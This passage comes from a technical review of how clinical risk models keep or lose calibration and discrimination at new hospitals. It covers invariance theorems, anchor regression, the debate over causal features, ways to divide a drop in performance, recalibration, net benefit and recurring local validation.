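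$$P(Y=1 \mid f(X)=\alpha,\, E=e) = P(Y=1 \mid f(X)=\alpha,\, E=e')$$

Wald and colleagues prove a lemma that links calibration and invariance. A model that is calibrated in every environment is invariant, because both sides of the second equation equal $\alpha$. Conversely, a single correction can make an invariant model calibrated at every hospital. For example, if a prediction of 0.9 corresponds to an observed frequency of 0.8 at every hospital, the developer can replace 0.9 with 0.8, and correct every other prediction in the same way. This cannot increase the mean squared error at any hospital, because the observed frequency in a group of patients is the single prediction that minimises this error for the group.

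No such correction exists for the model in the opening example, because any number that replaces 0.9 will be wrong for at least one of the two hospitals.

The lemma covers only the hospitals in the data. To say anything about an unseen hospital, Wald and colleagues need further assumptions.

### The linear-Gaussian theorem

Their main theorem assumes that all the features are effects of the outcome. Some are stable, meaning that their distribution within each group (patients with the outcome and patients without it) is the same at every hospital. The other $d$ features are shortcuts, whose means and covariances vary between hospitals. All features follow normal distributions within each group, and the outcome is equally common everywhere. The model is linear. It adds up the features with fixed weights to get a score $s$, then turns the score into a probability.

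Under these assumptions, the real risk of a patient at hospital $i$ depends on two quantities. $D_i$ is the difference in mean score between patients with and without the outcome, and $V_i$ is the variance of the score within each group. If $\eta$ is the outcome frequency and the features are centred midway between the two groups, then:

$$\ln \frac{P(Y=1 \mid s,\, E=i)}{P(Y=0 \mid s,\, E=i)} = \ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta} + \frac{D_i}{V_i}\, s$$

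The model can be calibrated everywhere only if $D_i/V_i$ is the same at every hospital. Stable features contribute equally to $D_i$ and $V_i$ at each hospital, but shortcuts do not. Each hospital therefore adds an equation that the shortcut weights must satisfy. Nonzero shortcut weights can satisfy a few of these equations by chance, but not many.

The theorem applies when there are more than $2d$ training environments in general position. Any linear classifier that is calibrated in all of them then gives every shortcut a weight of zero, so it is also calibrated in every other environment that fits the assumptions. "General position" excludes special coincidences among the environments' means and covariances. Wald and colleagues prove that these coincidences have probability zero if the environments vary freely.

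An invented example with one shortcut shows why two hospitals may be too few. Half of the patients at each hospital have the outcome. The stable feature has a variance of 1 and differs by 1 on average between patients with and without the outcome. Within each of these groups, the stable feature and the shortcut are independent. The model's logit is 1.5 times the sum of the two features.

| Hospital | Average difference in shortcut | Variance of shortcut | Real risk at a prediction of 90% | AUROC of model | AUROC of stable feature alone |
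|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 90% | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| B | 1.25 | 0.5 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 68% | 0.69 | 0.76 |

The model is perfectly calibrated at A and B, although it gives the shortcut as much weight as the stable feature. The shortcut is stronger at A but also noisier, and the two differences cancel. At C, where the shortcut carries no information, the model is badly overconfident and ranks patients worse than the stable feature would alone. The theorem requires at least three hospitals here. The choice of hospitals also matters, because data from A and C would have revealed the problem without B.

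### What the theorem would demand of an embedding

If a foundation model's representation of a patient, also called an embedding, had 1,000 shortcut dimensions, the theorem would require at least 2,001 environments. Wald and colleagues also prove a result for a simpler case, where the shortcuts at each hospital are uncorrelated and have equal variance. That result needs only $d+2$ environments, or 1,002.

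No clinical dataset described so far includes close to 2,001 hospitals. If each of Comet's 310 health systems counted as one environment, the main theorem would cover at most 154 shortcut dimensions. It would cover at most 103 with the 208 hospitals in eICU-CRD, and only one with three hospitals. Each hospital also needs enough patients for the evaluator to measure calibration there. With the suggested minimum of 200 events and a death rate of 1.8%, 2,001 hospitals would need about 22 million patients in total.

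The theorem gives a sufficient number of environments, not a minimum, so fewer may be enough if they differ in the right ways. An embedding of 1,000 numbers may also contain far fewer than 1,000 shortcut dimensions, for example if hospitals differ mainly in their scanners, but an evaluator has no direct way to count those dimensions.

The other assumptions are at least as restrictive. The theorem applies only if the evaluator knows each hospital's calibration exactly, but real data only give estimates. It also covers only a linear classifier on normally distributed features. A probe is linear, but the embeddings it uses may not be normally distributed. Wald and colleagues regard their theory as motivation for their methods, not a full justification.

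### Three methods and the 2021 results

Wald and colleagues derived three methods from this idea:

- Model selection. Among models that reach a chosen accuracy on validation data, the developer picks the one with the lowest average ECE, computed separately in each training environment.
- Post-processing. Isotonic regression replaces each prediction with a value from a fitted curve that never decreases. The ordinary version fits the curve to the pooled data. The robust version chooses the curve with the smallest error in the worst environment.
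- A training penalty. CLOvE (Calibration Loss Over Environments) adds a measure of each environment's calibration error to the training loss. Wald and colleagues used it to fine-tune the top layers of models that they had already trained.

They tested model selection on Colored MNIST, a set of artificially coloured handwritten digits. A digit's colour predicts its label in training, and this association reverses in the test data. Across 300 models, average expected calibration error (ECE) in the training environments correlated at −0.92 with accuracy on the test data.

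They tested the other two methods on WILDS, a benchmark of real datasets with distribution shift. The table gives the accuracy of models that began with plain training, which minimises the average error over the pooled training data.

| Dataset | Test environment | Plain training | Pooled isotonic | Robust isotonic | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (tumour detection) | A new hospital | 66.7% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
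| FMoW (satellite images) | Worst new region | 32.6% | 33.1% | 37.2% | 44.2% |

The result for satellite images is clear, because accuracy varied by less than two percentage points between training runs. The hospital result is much less certain. Accuracy with plain training had a standard deviation of 14.4 points over four runs, so chance could explain much of the nine-point gain. About half of that gain came from pooled isotonic regression, which ignores the differences between hospitals, and the robust version brought no further improvement.

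Isotonic regression can't have removed a shortcut. It never reverses the model's ranking of two patients, so it improved accuracy only by changing which patients had a predicted probability above 50%.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the tumour classifier was a DenseNet, an older type of image network. In Koyun's tests on the same collection of hospitals, probes on pretrained models already ranked patches well at new hospitals, so a calibration penalty would probably have less to correct.

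### Training clinical models for invariance

Later studies tried to build invariance into clinical models and paid more attention to how hospitals differ. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, assume that a patient's record reflects both physiology and local practice, such as when doctors order tests, and that only physiology determines the outcome. They train a representation by adding two terms to the usual loss. The first makes it harder for an adversary to identify the hospital from the representation, and the second penalises differences between hospitals in the best linear classifier.

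The records came from four hospital systems, three for training and one for testing. The tasks were to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and acute deterioration within 48 hours. All models had about 40 million parameters.

| Model | AUROC, training hospitals | AUROC, held-out hospital | ECE, training hospitals | ECE, held-out hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked pretraining, then fine-tuning | 0.861 | 0.812 | 0.034 | 0.061 |
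| Supervised training only | 0.865 | 0.819 | 0.031 | 0.055 |
| Practice-invariant training | 0.867 | 0.842 | 0.027 | 0.039 |

Compared with supervised training, AUROC at the held-out hospital was 2.3 points higher and ECE was 29% lower. The gain at the training hospitals was tiny, so a test on held-out patients from those hospitals would hardly have distinguished the two models. A separate classifier identified the hospital from the representation with 39.7% accuracy, down from 72.1%. AUROC was 0.831 without the adversary and 0.834 without the penalty, so each seems to contribute.

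This evidence is promising but thin. Zhang and Li do not name the hospital systems or report patient numbers or confidence intervals. They tested on only one held-out hospital system, and another might have given a different result. Masked pretraining did not improve robustness in their test, whereas Guo and colleagues found in 2023 that pretraining reduced the decline in AUROC over time on some tasks.

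Their assumption about practice is also doubtful, because hospitals differ in treatment, which affects outcomes directly. Hospitals also differ in their patients' ages, and the adversary can't separate useful information about age from a hospital's habit of ordering tests.

Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, provide evidence from many more hospitals. They combined nine intensive-care databases from three continents, with about 400,000 patients. Anchor regression adds a penalty to ordinary least squares. If $r_i$ is the observed value minus the prediction for patient $i$, and $\bar r_e$ is the average of these errors over the $n_e$ patients in database $e$, it minimises:

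$$\sum_e \left[\, \sum_{i \in e} r_i^2 + (\gamma - 1)\, n_e\, \bar r_e^{\,2} \right]$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the method is ordinary least squares. A larger $\gamma$ pushes the average error in each database towards zero, so the method in effect encourages mean calibration, the least demanding level of calibration, in every environment. Londschien and colleagues also built a version that uses boosted decision trees.

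They held out each database in turn and predicted creatinine, a marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. The tree version reduced the mean squared error by about 1% in four of the databases and by about 3% in the least similar of the nine, from a children's hospital in China. For some databases the benefit was larger than these percentages suggest, because a model trained only on local data would have needed about twice as many patients to match the improved model. But at the children's hospital, a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients matched the external model, even when the external model used the penalty.

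A hospital may not get the full gain either, because someone has to choose $\gamma$ without seeing its data. When Londschien and colleagues chose it by holding out each training database in turn, they usually got a value between 1 and 4, which was too small for the most dissimilar databases. The penalty also helped when they grouped patients by diagnosis codes, which violates the theory's assumptions. They took this as a sign that the method is robust. It could also mean that part of the benefit comes from ordinary regularisation and has little to do with causes.

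In *DISCERN*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove only the associations that come from how each cohort enrols patients. Suppose an Alzheimer's study recruits patients who are older than its controls. Brain volume and memory both decline with age, so a model can use either as a sign of age, and the two will seem to confirm each other. DISCERN estimates which combination of variables carries the effect of enrolment, then evaluates the other evidence relative to it.

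The correction worked well in simulations where Zhu and colleagues supplied the true underlying variables. When they reversed the association between background factors and disease, the AUROC for disease state was 0.043 without the correction and 0.883 with it. When they strengthened the association, the uncorrected model did better (0.995 against 0.880). Removing the enrolment effect therefore lowers the AUROC if the association persists at the new hospital.

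The correction failed when the model had to learn the underlying variables from raw measurements, as it always must with real data. AUROC after the reversal in this simulation was 0.118, far worse than chance. DISCERN still improved the AUROC for in-hospital death by about 0.036 over plain training of a matching model, both from eICU to MIMIC-IV and in the other direction. Given the failure in simulation, this gain may not come from the source the theory proposes. Zhu and colleagues call the clinical results exploratory, partly because they had looked at some of the test cohorts during earlier development.

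### The case for using every feature

The most direct challenge to these methods is Nastl and Hardt's 2024 paper, *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* They took 16 prediction tasks, including diabetes, sepsis, readmission and death in hospital. For each task, they used published research and medical advice to select the features that almost certainly cause the outcome, and also made a broader selection of "arguably causal" features. They trained models on each selection and on all the features, then tested them in a new domain, such as a different group of patients.

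Models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training domain and the new one on all 16 tasks, allowing for error bars. On seven tasks, their accuracy also fell significantly less between domains than the causal models' accuracy did. Adding features that are effects of the outcome improved the causal models in new domains on all five tasks that had such features. This is surprising because models trained only on the effects sometimes did extremely badly there.

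Nastl and Hardt tried five causal methods on the eight tasks with enough training domains. One was invariant risk minimisation, which is designed to learn a representation for which the same classifier is best in every domain. None of the five did better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

Earlier benchmarks had found similar results. Nastl and Hardt cite a study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which no domain-generalisation method (one that uses several training domains to prepare for an unseen one) consistently beat plain training when tested on images. They also cite a similar finding for tabular data from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), the source of 14 of their tasks. Londschien and colleagues cite further work, including a 2024 study by Rockenschaub and colleagues, in which such methods brought little benefit in intensive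 care.

Nastl and Hardt suggest a simple reason. If domains differ only in how common each combination of features is, the best classifier in one domain is the best in all of them, so there is no reason to leave out any feature. Van Amsterdam's calibration theorem concerns the same kind of shift.

### Replies to Nastl and Hardt

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that the experiment did not meet the conditions of causal theory. They examined the three tasks with the largest gap between causal and all-feature models, which were predicting income, voting and public health insurance. They found that the relation between many supposedly causal features and the outcome changed markedly between domains, as with place of birth in the income task. Either these features were not really causes or unrecorded variables confounded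 them. Many non-causal features were stable.

This explains the result, but it doesn't show that the method works in practice. Nastl and Hardt chose the features as a careful developer would, and they checked that changing the classification of any one feature made little difference. If experts can't reliably identify stable causes of income, they'll find it even harder to identify stable causes in a health record with thousands of codes. Nastl and Hardt doubt that the theory's assumptions hold in typical data, though they don't dispute the theory itself.

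Machlanski and colleagues also argue that the shifts were too mild. Their own simulation has one causal feature and several others whose effect on the outcome reverses in the test data, and there the causal model wins. A simplified version with a single non-causal feature shows how large a shift has to be. Suppose this feature has a variance of 1 and a coefficient of 1 in training, and its coefficient at the new hospital is $s$. If the noise also has a variance of 1, the mean squared errors at the new hospital are:

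$$\text{all features: } 1 + (1-s)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{causal feature only: } 1 + s^2$$

The two models' errors are equal at $s = 0.5$, so dropping the unstable feature helps only if that feature loses more than half of its effect. At $s = 0.75$ the model with the feature is still much better, with an error of 1.06 against 1.56. At $s = -1$ it is worse, with an error of 5 against 2.

The same calculation illustrates the loss of predictive information. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives this loss as one of two reasons why plain training so often wins. The other is that developers usually can't tell from the training data which features are stable. In the paper's skin-cancer example, a model that uses only causes will work for patients with different skin tones, but it ignores every symptom. Adding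 one symptom that looks the same across skin tones might make the model more accurate and leave it just as stable.

Kostin and colleagues propose using labelled patients from the new hospital to choose between such candidates. For linear regression, they prove that the number of patients needed is roughly proportional to $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in error between the candidates at the new hospital. With far fewer patients, no method can choose reliably. Large shifts make $\Delta$ large, so causal knowledge is most useful when the new hospital differs most from those in the training data. The results of Londschien and colleagues fit this pattern.

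A further limitation, which matters more for clinical risk models, is that Nastl and Hardt measured accuracy, whereas causal theory's clearest prediction is about calibration. Suppose a model uses five causes of death in hospital and gives correct risks between 2% and 40%. Its accuracy is the same as that of a model that predicts survival for everyone, because no risk exceeds 50%. On seven of the 16 tasks, the causal models in the study similarly mostly predicted the more common outcome. Their accuracy does not show whether their calibration held up in the new domains. In the simulation by Fehr and colleagues, which did measure calibration, models based on causes held up best.

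### From known hospitals to an unseen one

Calibration in several hospitals does guarantee calibration in a new one if the new hospital's patients are a mixture of patients like theirs. Suppose a model is calibrated at hospitals A and B, and every patient at a new hospital is like those at A or those at B. Among patients with a prediction of 0.9, 90% of each type have the outcome, so 90% of any mixture do too. This needs no assumption about linear models or shortcuts. For the model in the opening example, the outcome frequency among these patients at such a hospital would be between 85% and 95%.

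A new hospital is not a mixture of the known hospitals if, like Hospital C in the table above, it has a scanner or an ordering policy that none of them has. Agreement among the known hospitals is informative about such a hospital only to the extent that they already differ in the relevant way. Ten hospitals with the same habit of ordering lactate will agree with each other, however much the model relies on whether lactate was ordered.

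Disagreement between known hospitals is stronger evidence, but it doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut. In the earlier diagnosis example, the same prediction was right at one hospital and wrong at the other only because the hospitals had different disease rates. Wald and colleagues' theorem rules this case out by assuming that the outcome is equally common everywhere.

Hospitals can also appear to agree because the samples are small. An evaluator needs about 140 patients with a prediction near 0.9 at each hospital to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between outcome rates of 85% and 95%. For a rare outcome, few hospitals will have that many. The evaluator also has to look at AUROC, because a constant prediction can pass this check too.

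It is therefore useful to require calibration at each known hospital, not just in the pooled data, before a new hospital considers a model. But even if all the theorem's assumptions held, ten hospitals would be enough to rule out only four shortcut dimensions. Good calibration at ten hospitals is a reason to test the model at an eleventh, but it can't replace that test.

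## Finding the cause of a failure and deciding whether to recalibrate

A model that fails at a new hospital may need a new intercept, a corrected input, a new probe or no change at all. Calibration and AUROC narrow down the possibilities, but the same pair of results can have several causes. An evaluator can look for the cause in four steps:

1. Check that the outcome has the same definition at both hospitals and that the model receives the inputs it expects.
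2. Compare the patients at the two hospitals.
3. Test whether the relation between features and outcome has changed.
4. Choose a remedy, and test it on patients whose data did not influence the choice.

Data errors come first because they can look like any of the other causes and are often cheap to fix.

### Outcome definitions and missing inputs

*Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which researchers looked for the source of miscalibration. In one, a calculator underestimated the risk of prostate cancer in later patients. Its training data came from a period when doctors took six tissue samples per biopsy. They now take 12, which probably finds more cancers. The training data also included every family history of the disease, even mild cases in distant relatives. Doctors in ordinary clinics tend to record only the alarming cases,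 so a recorded family history is a stronger sign of risk there.

Missing inputs can do more damage than a changed definition. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five conventional classifiers to detect chronic kidney disease, using data on 400 patients from a hospital in India. On held-out patients, every classifier had an AUROC of 1.00, and the best-calibrated version of each had an ECE of at most 0.022. On 97 patients from MIMIC-IV, AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.58 and ECE between 0.68 and 0.76. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing from the MIMIC-IV data, and 23.7% of those patients had the disease, compared with 62.5% in the Indian data.

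The study has too few patients and too many differences to separate the causes, but its results suggest a problem with the inputs. Eniolade defined kidney disease in MIMIC-IV by a formula based on creatinine, which is also one of the inputs, so a model that used creatinine properly should have ranked these patients well. The logistic regression had an ECE of 0.76 when only 24% of patients had the disease, so it must have given almost everyone a risk close to 100%. An evaluator who sees this pattern should check the units and coding of every input before considering any other explanation.

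Missing inputs are not always the cause of a failure. The blood pressure model in *When Validation Fails* used 22 features, but eICU had only 16 of them, so the researchers filled in the other six with typical values from the training data. To test whether this caused the failure, they trained another model on just the 16 shared features, using only patients with complete data. Its $R^2$ was 0.214 on MIMIC-III and −0.115 on eICU, so missing inputs did not explain the failure. Giving more weight to training patients who resembled those in eICU did not help either, which is some evidence against a simple difference in case-mix as the cause.

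The cause of the fall in $R^2$ from 0.214 to −0.115 is still unknown. It could be a constant error in the predictions, which a hospital could correct by changing the intercept. The reported errors imply that blood pressure in this eICU sample had a standard deviation of about 16 mmHg, so a constant error of about 9 mmHg would be enough to cause the fall. The study does not rule this out. Recalibration barely helped, but according to the methods section, the researchers fitted it on MIMIC-III patients rather than local ones.

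### Comparing the patients

AUROC can fall at a new hospital simply because its patients are more alike than those in the development data. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the median in new data to 0.68. About a third of the fall therefore came from the new patients, who were in clinical trials and so resembled each other more than usual. The rest has another cause, such as overfitting or a change in how the predictors relate to the outcome.

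Even comparing outcome frequencies between hospitals is informative about calibration. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* tested models that predict whether colorectal cancer will return within five years of liver surgery. A model trained at Johns Hopkins, where recurrence was common, had an ICI below 0.10 at two hospitals with similar recurrence. In Graz, where recurrence was much rarer, its ICI was nearly 0.35. Across all pairs of hospitals whose patients had surgery alone, the correlation between the difference in recurrence and ICI was 0.80.

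Part of this correlation is automatic, because if a model's average prediction stays near the outcome frequency in its training data, that average will be wrong by roughly the difference between the training frequency and the frequency in the new data. The comparison is still useful to a hospital that must choose between existing models and has too few outcomes to recalibrate any of them.

### Dividing a drop in performance

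An evaluator can estimate how much of a drop comes from changed patients and how much from a changed relation. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, start from a standard formula. Let $Z_A(x)$ be the model's average loss at hospital A for patients with features $x$, where the loss can be any measure of error, and let $Z_B(x)$ be the same for hospital B. With $\mathbb{E}_A$ and $\mathbb{E}_B$ as averages over each hospital's patients:

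$$\mathbb{E}_B[Z_B] - \mathbb{E}_A[Z_A] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_B[Z_A] - \mathbb{E}_A[Z_A]}_{\text{changed patients}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_B[Z_B - Z_A]}_{\text{changed relation}}$$

The earlier prognosis example illustrates this if we change the real risk of the high-risk group at hospital B to 60%. The model still predicts 5% for low-risk patients and 40% for high-risk ones. The loss is the squared error, so its average is the Brier score.

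| Population | High-risk share | Brier score, low-risk group | Brier score, high-risk group | Overall Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 20% | 0.0475 | 0.24 | 0.086 |
| B's patients with A's risks | 60% | 0.0475 | 0.24 | 0.163 |
| Hospital B | 60% | 0.0475 | 0.28 | 0.187 |

The Brier score rises by 0.101, of which 0.077 comes from a change in the mix of patients and 0.024 from a change in how their features relate to outcomes. Most of the rise needs no repair, because outcomes are harder to predict for patients with a 40% risk than for those with a 5% risk, even when both predictions are right.

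The division can also hide a calibration error. Suppose hospital B has a treatment that halves the high-risk group's risk from 40% to 20%. The model's predictions for this group are now 20 percentage points too high, yet the overall Brier score is 0.139, lower than the 0.163 it would have been without the treatment. The treatment makes the outcome easier to predict, which lowers the score by more than the calibration error raises it. The evaluator should therefore also check calibration within each group.

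The formula also requires an estimate of how the model would perform at hospital A on every type of patient at hospital B, which is impossible for types that A never treats. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, solve this problem by comparing the relation only among patients who are common at both hospitals:

1. Pool the patients and train a classifier to predict which hospital each one came from.
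2. Weight each patient by the classifier's probability that they came from the other hospital, assuming equal numbers from both.
3. Compute the model's weighted average loss at each hospital. The difference is the part due to a changed relation.
4. Attribute the rest of the drop to changed patients.

In the example above, high-risk patients would make up 36% of the shared population. The part due to the changed relation would then be 0.014 instead of 0.024, so its exact size depends on the choice of population.

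Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data with shifts they had created. A model that predicted employment had an accuracy of 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. They had left education out of the model's inputs, and education differs between the states, so the method attributed much of the drop to a changed relation between the inputs and employment. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another test, the training data overrepresented people aged 25 or under. The method attributed the drop to a change in the mix of people, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. When the training data contained nobody over 25, the model needed new data from older people.

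The method also works on an image model's internal representation, but this can be difficult with foundation models. If a probe can identify the hospital from the representation almost perfectly, hardly any images count as shared, and the result depends on a few unusual ones. The evaluator can instead use a short list of clinical variables, such as age, diagnosis and severity, but differences in anything missing from the list will then count as a changed relation.

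An average can hide a severe drop in performance in one group, so Singh and colleagues test whether any sufficiently large group has an unacceptable drop and then look for the variables that explain it. They applied this method to a conventional readmission model moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of ability to pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average and by 15.4% in one group that made up 42% of the new patients.

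The number of emergency visits best explained both the changed patients and the changed relation. The two hospitals' data turned out to come from different extraction procedures. Once Singh and colleagues corrected this, changed patients no longer caused a significant drop in any group. If the new hospital had recalibrated the model straight away, it might never have found the error.

A negative result from this test is weaker evidence. In one simulation with 8,000 patients from each hospital, the test detected a real change in the relation in only 56% of runs.

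### Recalibrating the worked examples

Recalibrating a model usually means estimating the calibration intercept and slope from local outcomes and using them to correct every prediction. Like temperature scaling in a binary task, this keeps the ranking of patients as long as the slope is positive. An intercept update fixes the slope at 1 and adds the same number, $\alpha$, to every logit.

In the diagnosis example, the necessary correction is the odds of disease at hospital B divided by the odds at hospital A:

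$$\frac{0.30/0.70}{0.10/0.90} = 3.86, \qquad \alpha = \ln 3.86 = 1.35$$

Multiplying the odds by 3.86 raises the prediction of 47% to 77% and the prediction of 2% to 9%, which are the real risks at hospital B. The same multiplier corrects every prediction, and AUROC stays at 0.85.

A hospital that estimates the intercept from few patients will get only a rough value. With 200 patients, the 95% interval would run from about 0.93 to 1.77. The corrected prediction for a patient with the finding could then be anywhere from 69% to 84%, though even 69% is much closer to the truth than the uncorrected 47%.

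In the shortcut example, the model predicts a 67% risk of melanoma for marked lesions and 5% for unmarked ones, but at hospital B the risk is 20% for both. Changing the intercept by −1.17 lowers the average prediction from 36% to the correct 20%, but the individual predictions become 38% and 2%, so each is still wrong by 18 percentage points. AUROC remains 0.50.

If the hospital also fits the slope, it will get a value near 0, and every lesion will receive a prediction of about 20%. The calibration curve will then look perfect, but the predictions will no longer distinguish one lesion from another. A fitted slope near 0 is therefore a useful warning. In the diagnosis example, the slope would be close to 1.

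The table lists common patterns of results at a new hospital and what to do about them.

| Result | Likely causes | Next check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC steady, slope near 1, intercept far from 0 | Different outcome frequency, outcome definition or treatment; hidden causes | Compare definitions and treatment policies | Correct the definition, or update the intercept |
| AUROC steady, slope far from 1 | Overconfident or overcautious probe | Measure the slope at the training hospital | Update intercept and slope |
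| AUROC lower, calibration good | Patients with more similar risks | Compare the spread of predicted risks | Keep the model if it still improves decisions |
| Both much worse | Faulty inputs, a shortcut or a changed relation | Check the inputs, divide the drop, edit suspected cues | Correct the inputs, train a local probe or reject the model |
| Both worse in one group only | Different measurement or care for that group | Divide the drop within the group | Correct the input, or update the model for that group |
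| Results worsen after the hospital starts using the model | Doctors act on the predictions | Find outcomes that the model did not influence | Do not recalibrate on the influenced outcomes |

Updating a model only where it fails can also protect other patients. Singh and colleagues tested a model of health insurance coverage, whose AUROC in one group fell to 0.42 when they retrained it for everyone. With a targeted update it was 0.66, although both intervals were wide.

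### Net benefit at a treatment threshold

Recalibration helps patients only if it changes what doctors do. Net benefit measures the value of those decisions. Suppose doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk is at least $R$. Of $N$ patients, they treat $TP$ who would have had the outcome and $FP$ who would not:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N} \times \frac{R}{1-R}$$

The threshold reflects how doctors weigh the harm of unnecessary treatment against the benefit of necessary treatment. American guidelines from 2013 recommended statins for people with a ten-year cardiovascular risk above 7.5%. As *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* explains, this threshold implies that the benefit of treating someone who would have had a cardiovascular event is about 12 times the harm of treating someone who would not.

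In the diagnosis example, suppose the threshold is 50%. The original model predicts at most 47%, so doctors at hospital B treat nobody and the net benefit is 0. After recalibration, they treat the 310 patients in every 1,000 who have the finding. Of these, 240 have the disease and the other 70 do not, so the net benefit is 0.240 − 0.070 = 0.17. If the threshold is 20%, doctors treat the same 310 patients with either version, so recalibration does not change the net benefit.

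*Recalibration Methods* proves more generally that, among all recalibrated versions of a model, those calibrated at the treatment threshold have the highest net benefit. A hospital with a single threshold can therefore give more weight to patients whose predicted risk is near it when fitting the intercept and slope. This makes the fit less precise, because the other patients count for less.

Recalibrating the shortcut model can prevent harm but cannot create a benefit. If doctors remove every lesion with a predicted risk of at least 25%, they remove the marked half when using the original model. The net benefit is −0.03, which is worse than removing nothing. After an intercept update, the marked lesions have a predicted risk of 38%, so doctors still remove them and the net benefit does not improve. After a slope update, every lesion has a predicted risk of 20%, so doctors remove none and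 the net benefit is 0.

Real models can have the same weakness. In the liver surgery study, a model trained in Graz had a calibration curve close to the diagonal for patients from the Cleveland Clinic. But its predictions ranged only from about 20% to 45%, and its net benefit was mostly the same as giving everyone chemotherapy. Models from Yokohama and Rotterdam predicted risks from about 30% to 90% for patients at Johns Hopkins, and had a higher net benefit than treating everyone or no one over a useful range of thresholds.

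The Graz model may also have been less well calibrated than its curve suggests. About 46% of the Cleveland patients had a recurrence or died within five years, which is at the top of the range of predictions.

### Whether to recalibrate before knowing the cause

Swaminathan and colleagues use the term "reflexive recalibration" for adjusting a model without asking why it was wrong. They imagine a model of cancer recurrence from hospital A that is miscalibrated at hospital B because the two hospitals' pathologists evaluate tumours differently. Researchers at B recalibrate it. Which version is better then depends on facts that the calibration data do not contain:

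- If B's approach is unusual, most other hospitals should use the original model.
- If A's approach is unusual, most should use the recalibrated model.
- If both are common, each hospital should choose the version that matches its own approach.
- If a third approach is also common, some hospitals need a third version.
- If B is about to adopt A's approach, even B should use the original.

The recalibrated model is the better choice for hospital B's own patients in every case except the last. The example is therefore mainly an argument against giving a recalibrated model to other hospitals, and against assuming that local conditions will stay the same.

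Their argument about knowledge is stronger. Once researchers know that clinics record family history differently from trials, every clinic can use that fact without collecting new data, whereas a new intercept for one hospital is of little use to the next. They also doubt that hospitals can validate every model locally, because about 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive-care unit and many of these units have fewer than five beds.

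A rough calculation supports this. A five-bed unit that is always full, with an average stay of four days and sepsis in one in ten patients, would see about 46 sepsis cases a year. It would need more than four years to reach the suggested minimum of 200, and its patients and treatments may have changed by then.

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues favour recurring local validation over external validation. Each hospital would test the model before using it and again at intervals. It can first run the model in silent mode, recording predictions without acting on them, and then fine-tune it on the collected data. They argue that models with operational inputs, such as how a hospital delivers care, perhaps should not work everywhere. They would question how a readmission model could do equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

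Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues recommend validating a model locally before a hospital uses it, then monitoring and updating it. *From bedside to bench* lists updating, recalibration and separate versions for different populations as possible responses when performance differs.

There is good evidence for checking locally. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting death from COVID-19 that researchers tested in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. The 95% prediction interval for the ratio of observed to predicted deaths ran from 0.23 to 1.89. A new hospital could therefore expect between about a quarter and nearly twice the predicted number of deaths, and would have to check its own data to find out where it fell in that range.

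The two positions are more compatible than they seem, and Nigam Shah of Stanford co-wrote both papers. Researchers can use local validation to establish that a model is wrong and then investigate why. Swaminathan and colleagues accept recalibration once researchers have investigated the cause, and say that even a partial understanding helps. The remaining disagreement is about what to do for patients in the meantime, especially since researchers cannot always find the cause, as *Recalibration Methods* points out.

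Waiting to recalibrate can also be harmful. Van Calster and colleagues cite EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. By the end of a study that ran from 2001 to 2011 in Great Britain and Ireland, its average prediction was 7.6%, while 2.8% of patients died. Its AUROC did not decline systematically. A surgeon who trusted those predictions might have refused patients who would probably have survived.

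If a hospital has ruled out data errors, AUROC is stable and the calibration slope is near 1, it seems reasonable to update the intercept immediately, treat the correction as provisional and keep looking for the cause. If AUROC has fallen sharply or the slope is near 0, recalibration would only make a useless model look better, and it is safer to stop showing its predictions to doctors.

Small hospitals have the most to gain from finding the cause of a model's failure. They can pool data with other hospitals to estimate a correction, but only if they know which hospitals share the relevant equipment, definitions or treatment policy.

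Hospitals that use a foundation model have another reason to investigate the cause of a failure, because dozens of probes may depend on the same pretrained model. If the model's vocabulary lacks a hospital's laboratory codes, every probe that relies on those results may perform worse. Adjusting the intercept separately for each outcome would hide the shared cause.

### What to report

Van Calster and colleagues advise researchers to follow TRIPOD, a reporting guideline for prediction models, and its extension TRIPOD-Cluster where appropriate. They also want researchers to define every predictor and make the model available for others to test. They question some journals' demand that every paper on a new model include an external validation, because researchers may then report only the one setting where the model did well.

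Recommendations on validation can be vague about what a test should establish. *Perspectives on validation of clinical predictive algorithms* (de Hond, Shah and colleagues, 2023) reviews statements from academics, regulators and funders. One academic guideline makes internal validation the minimum and recommends external validation "whenever possible". De Hond and colleagues object that the guideline does not make clear what "external" means or which type of generalisability it refers to.

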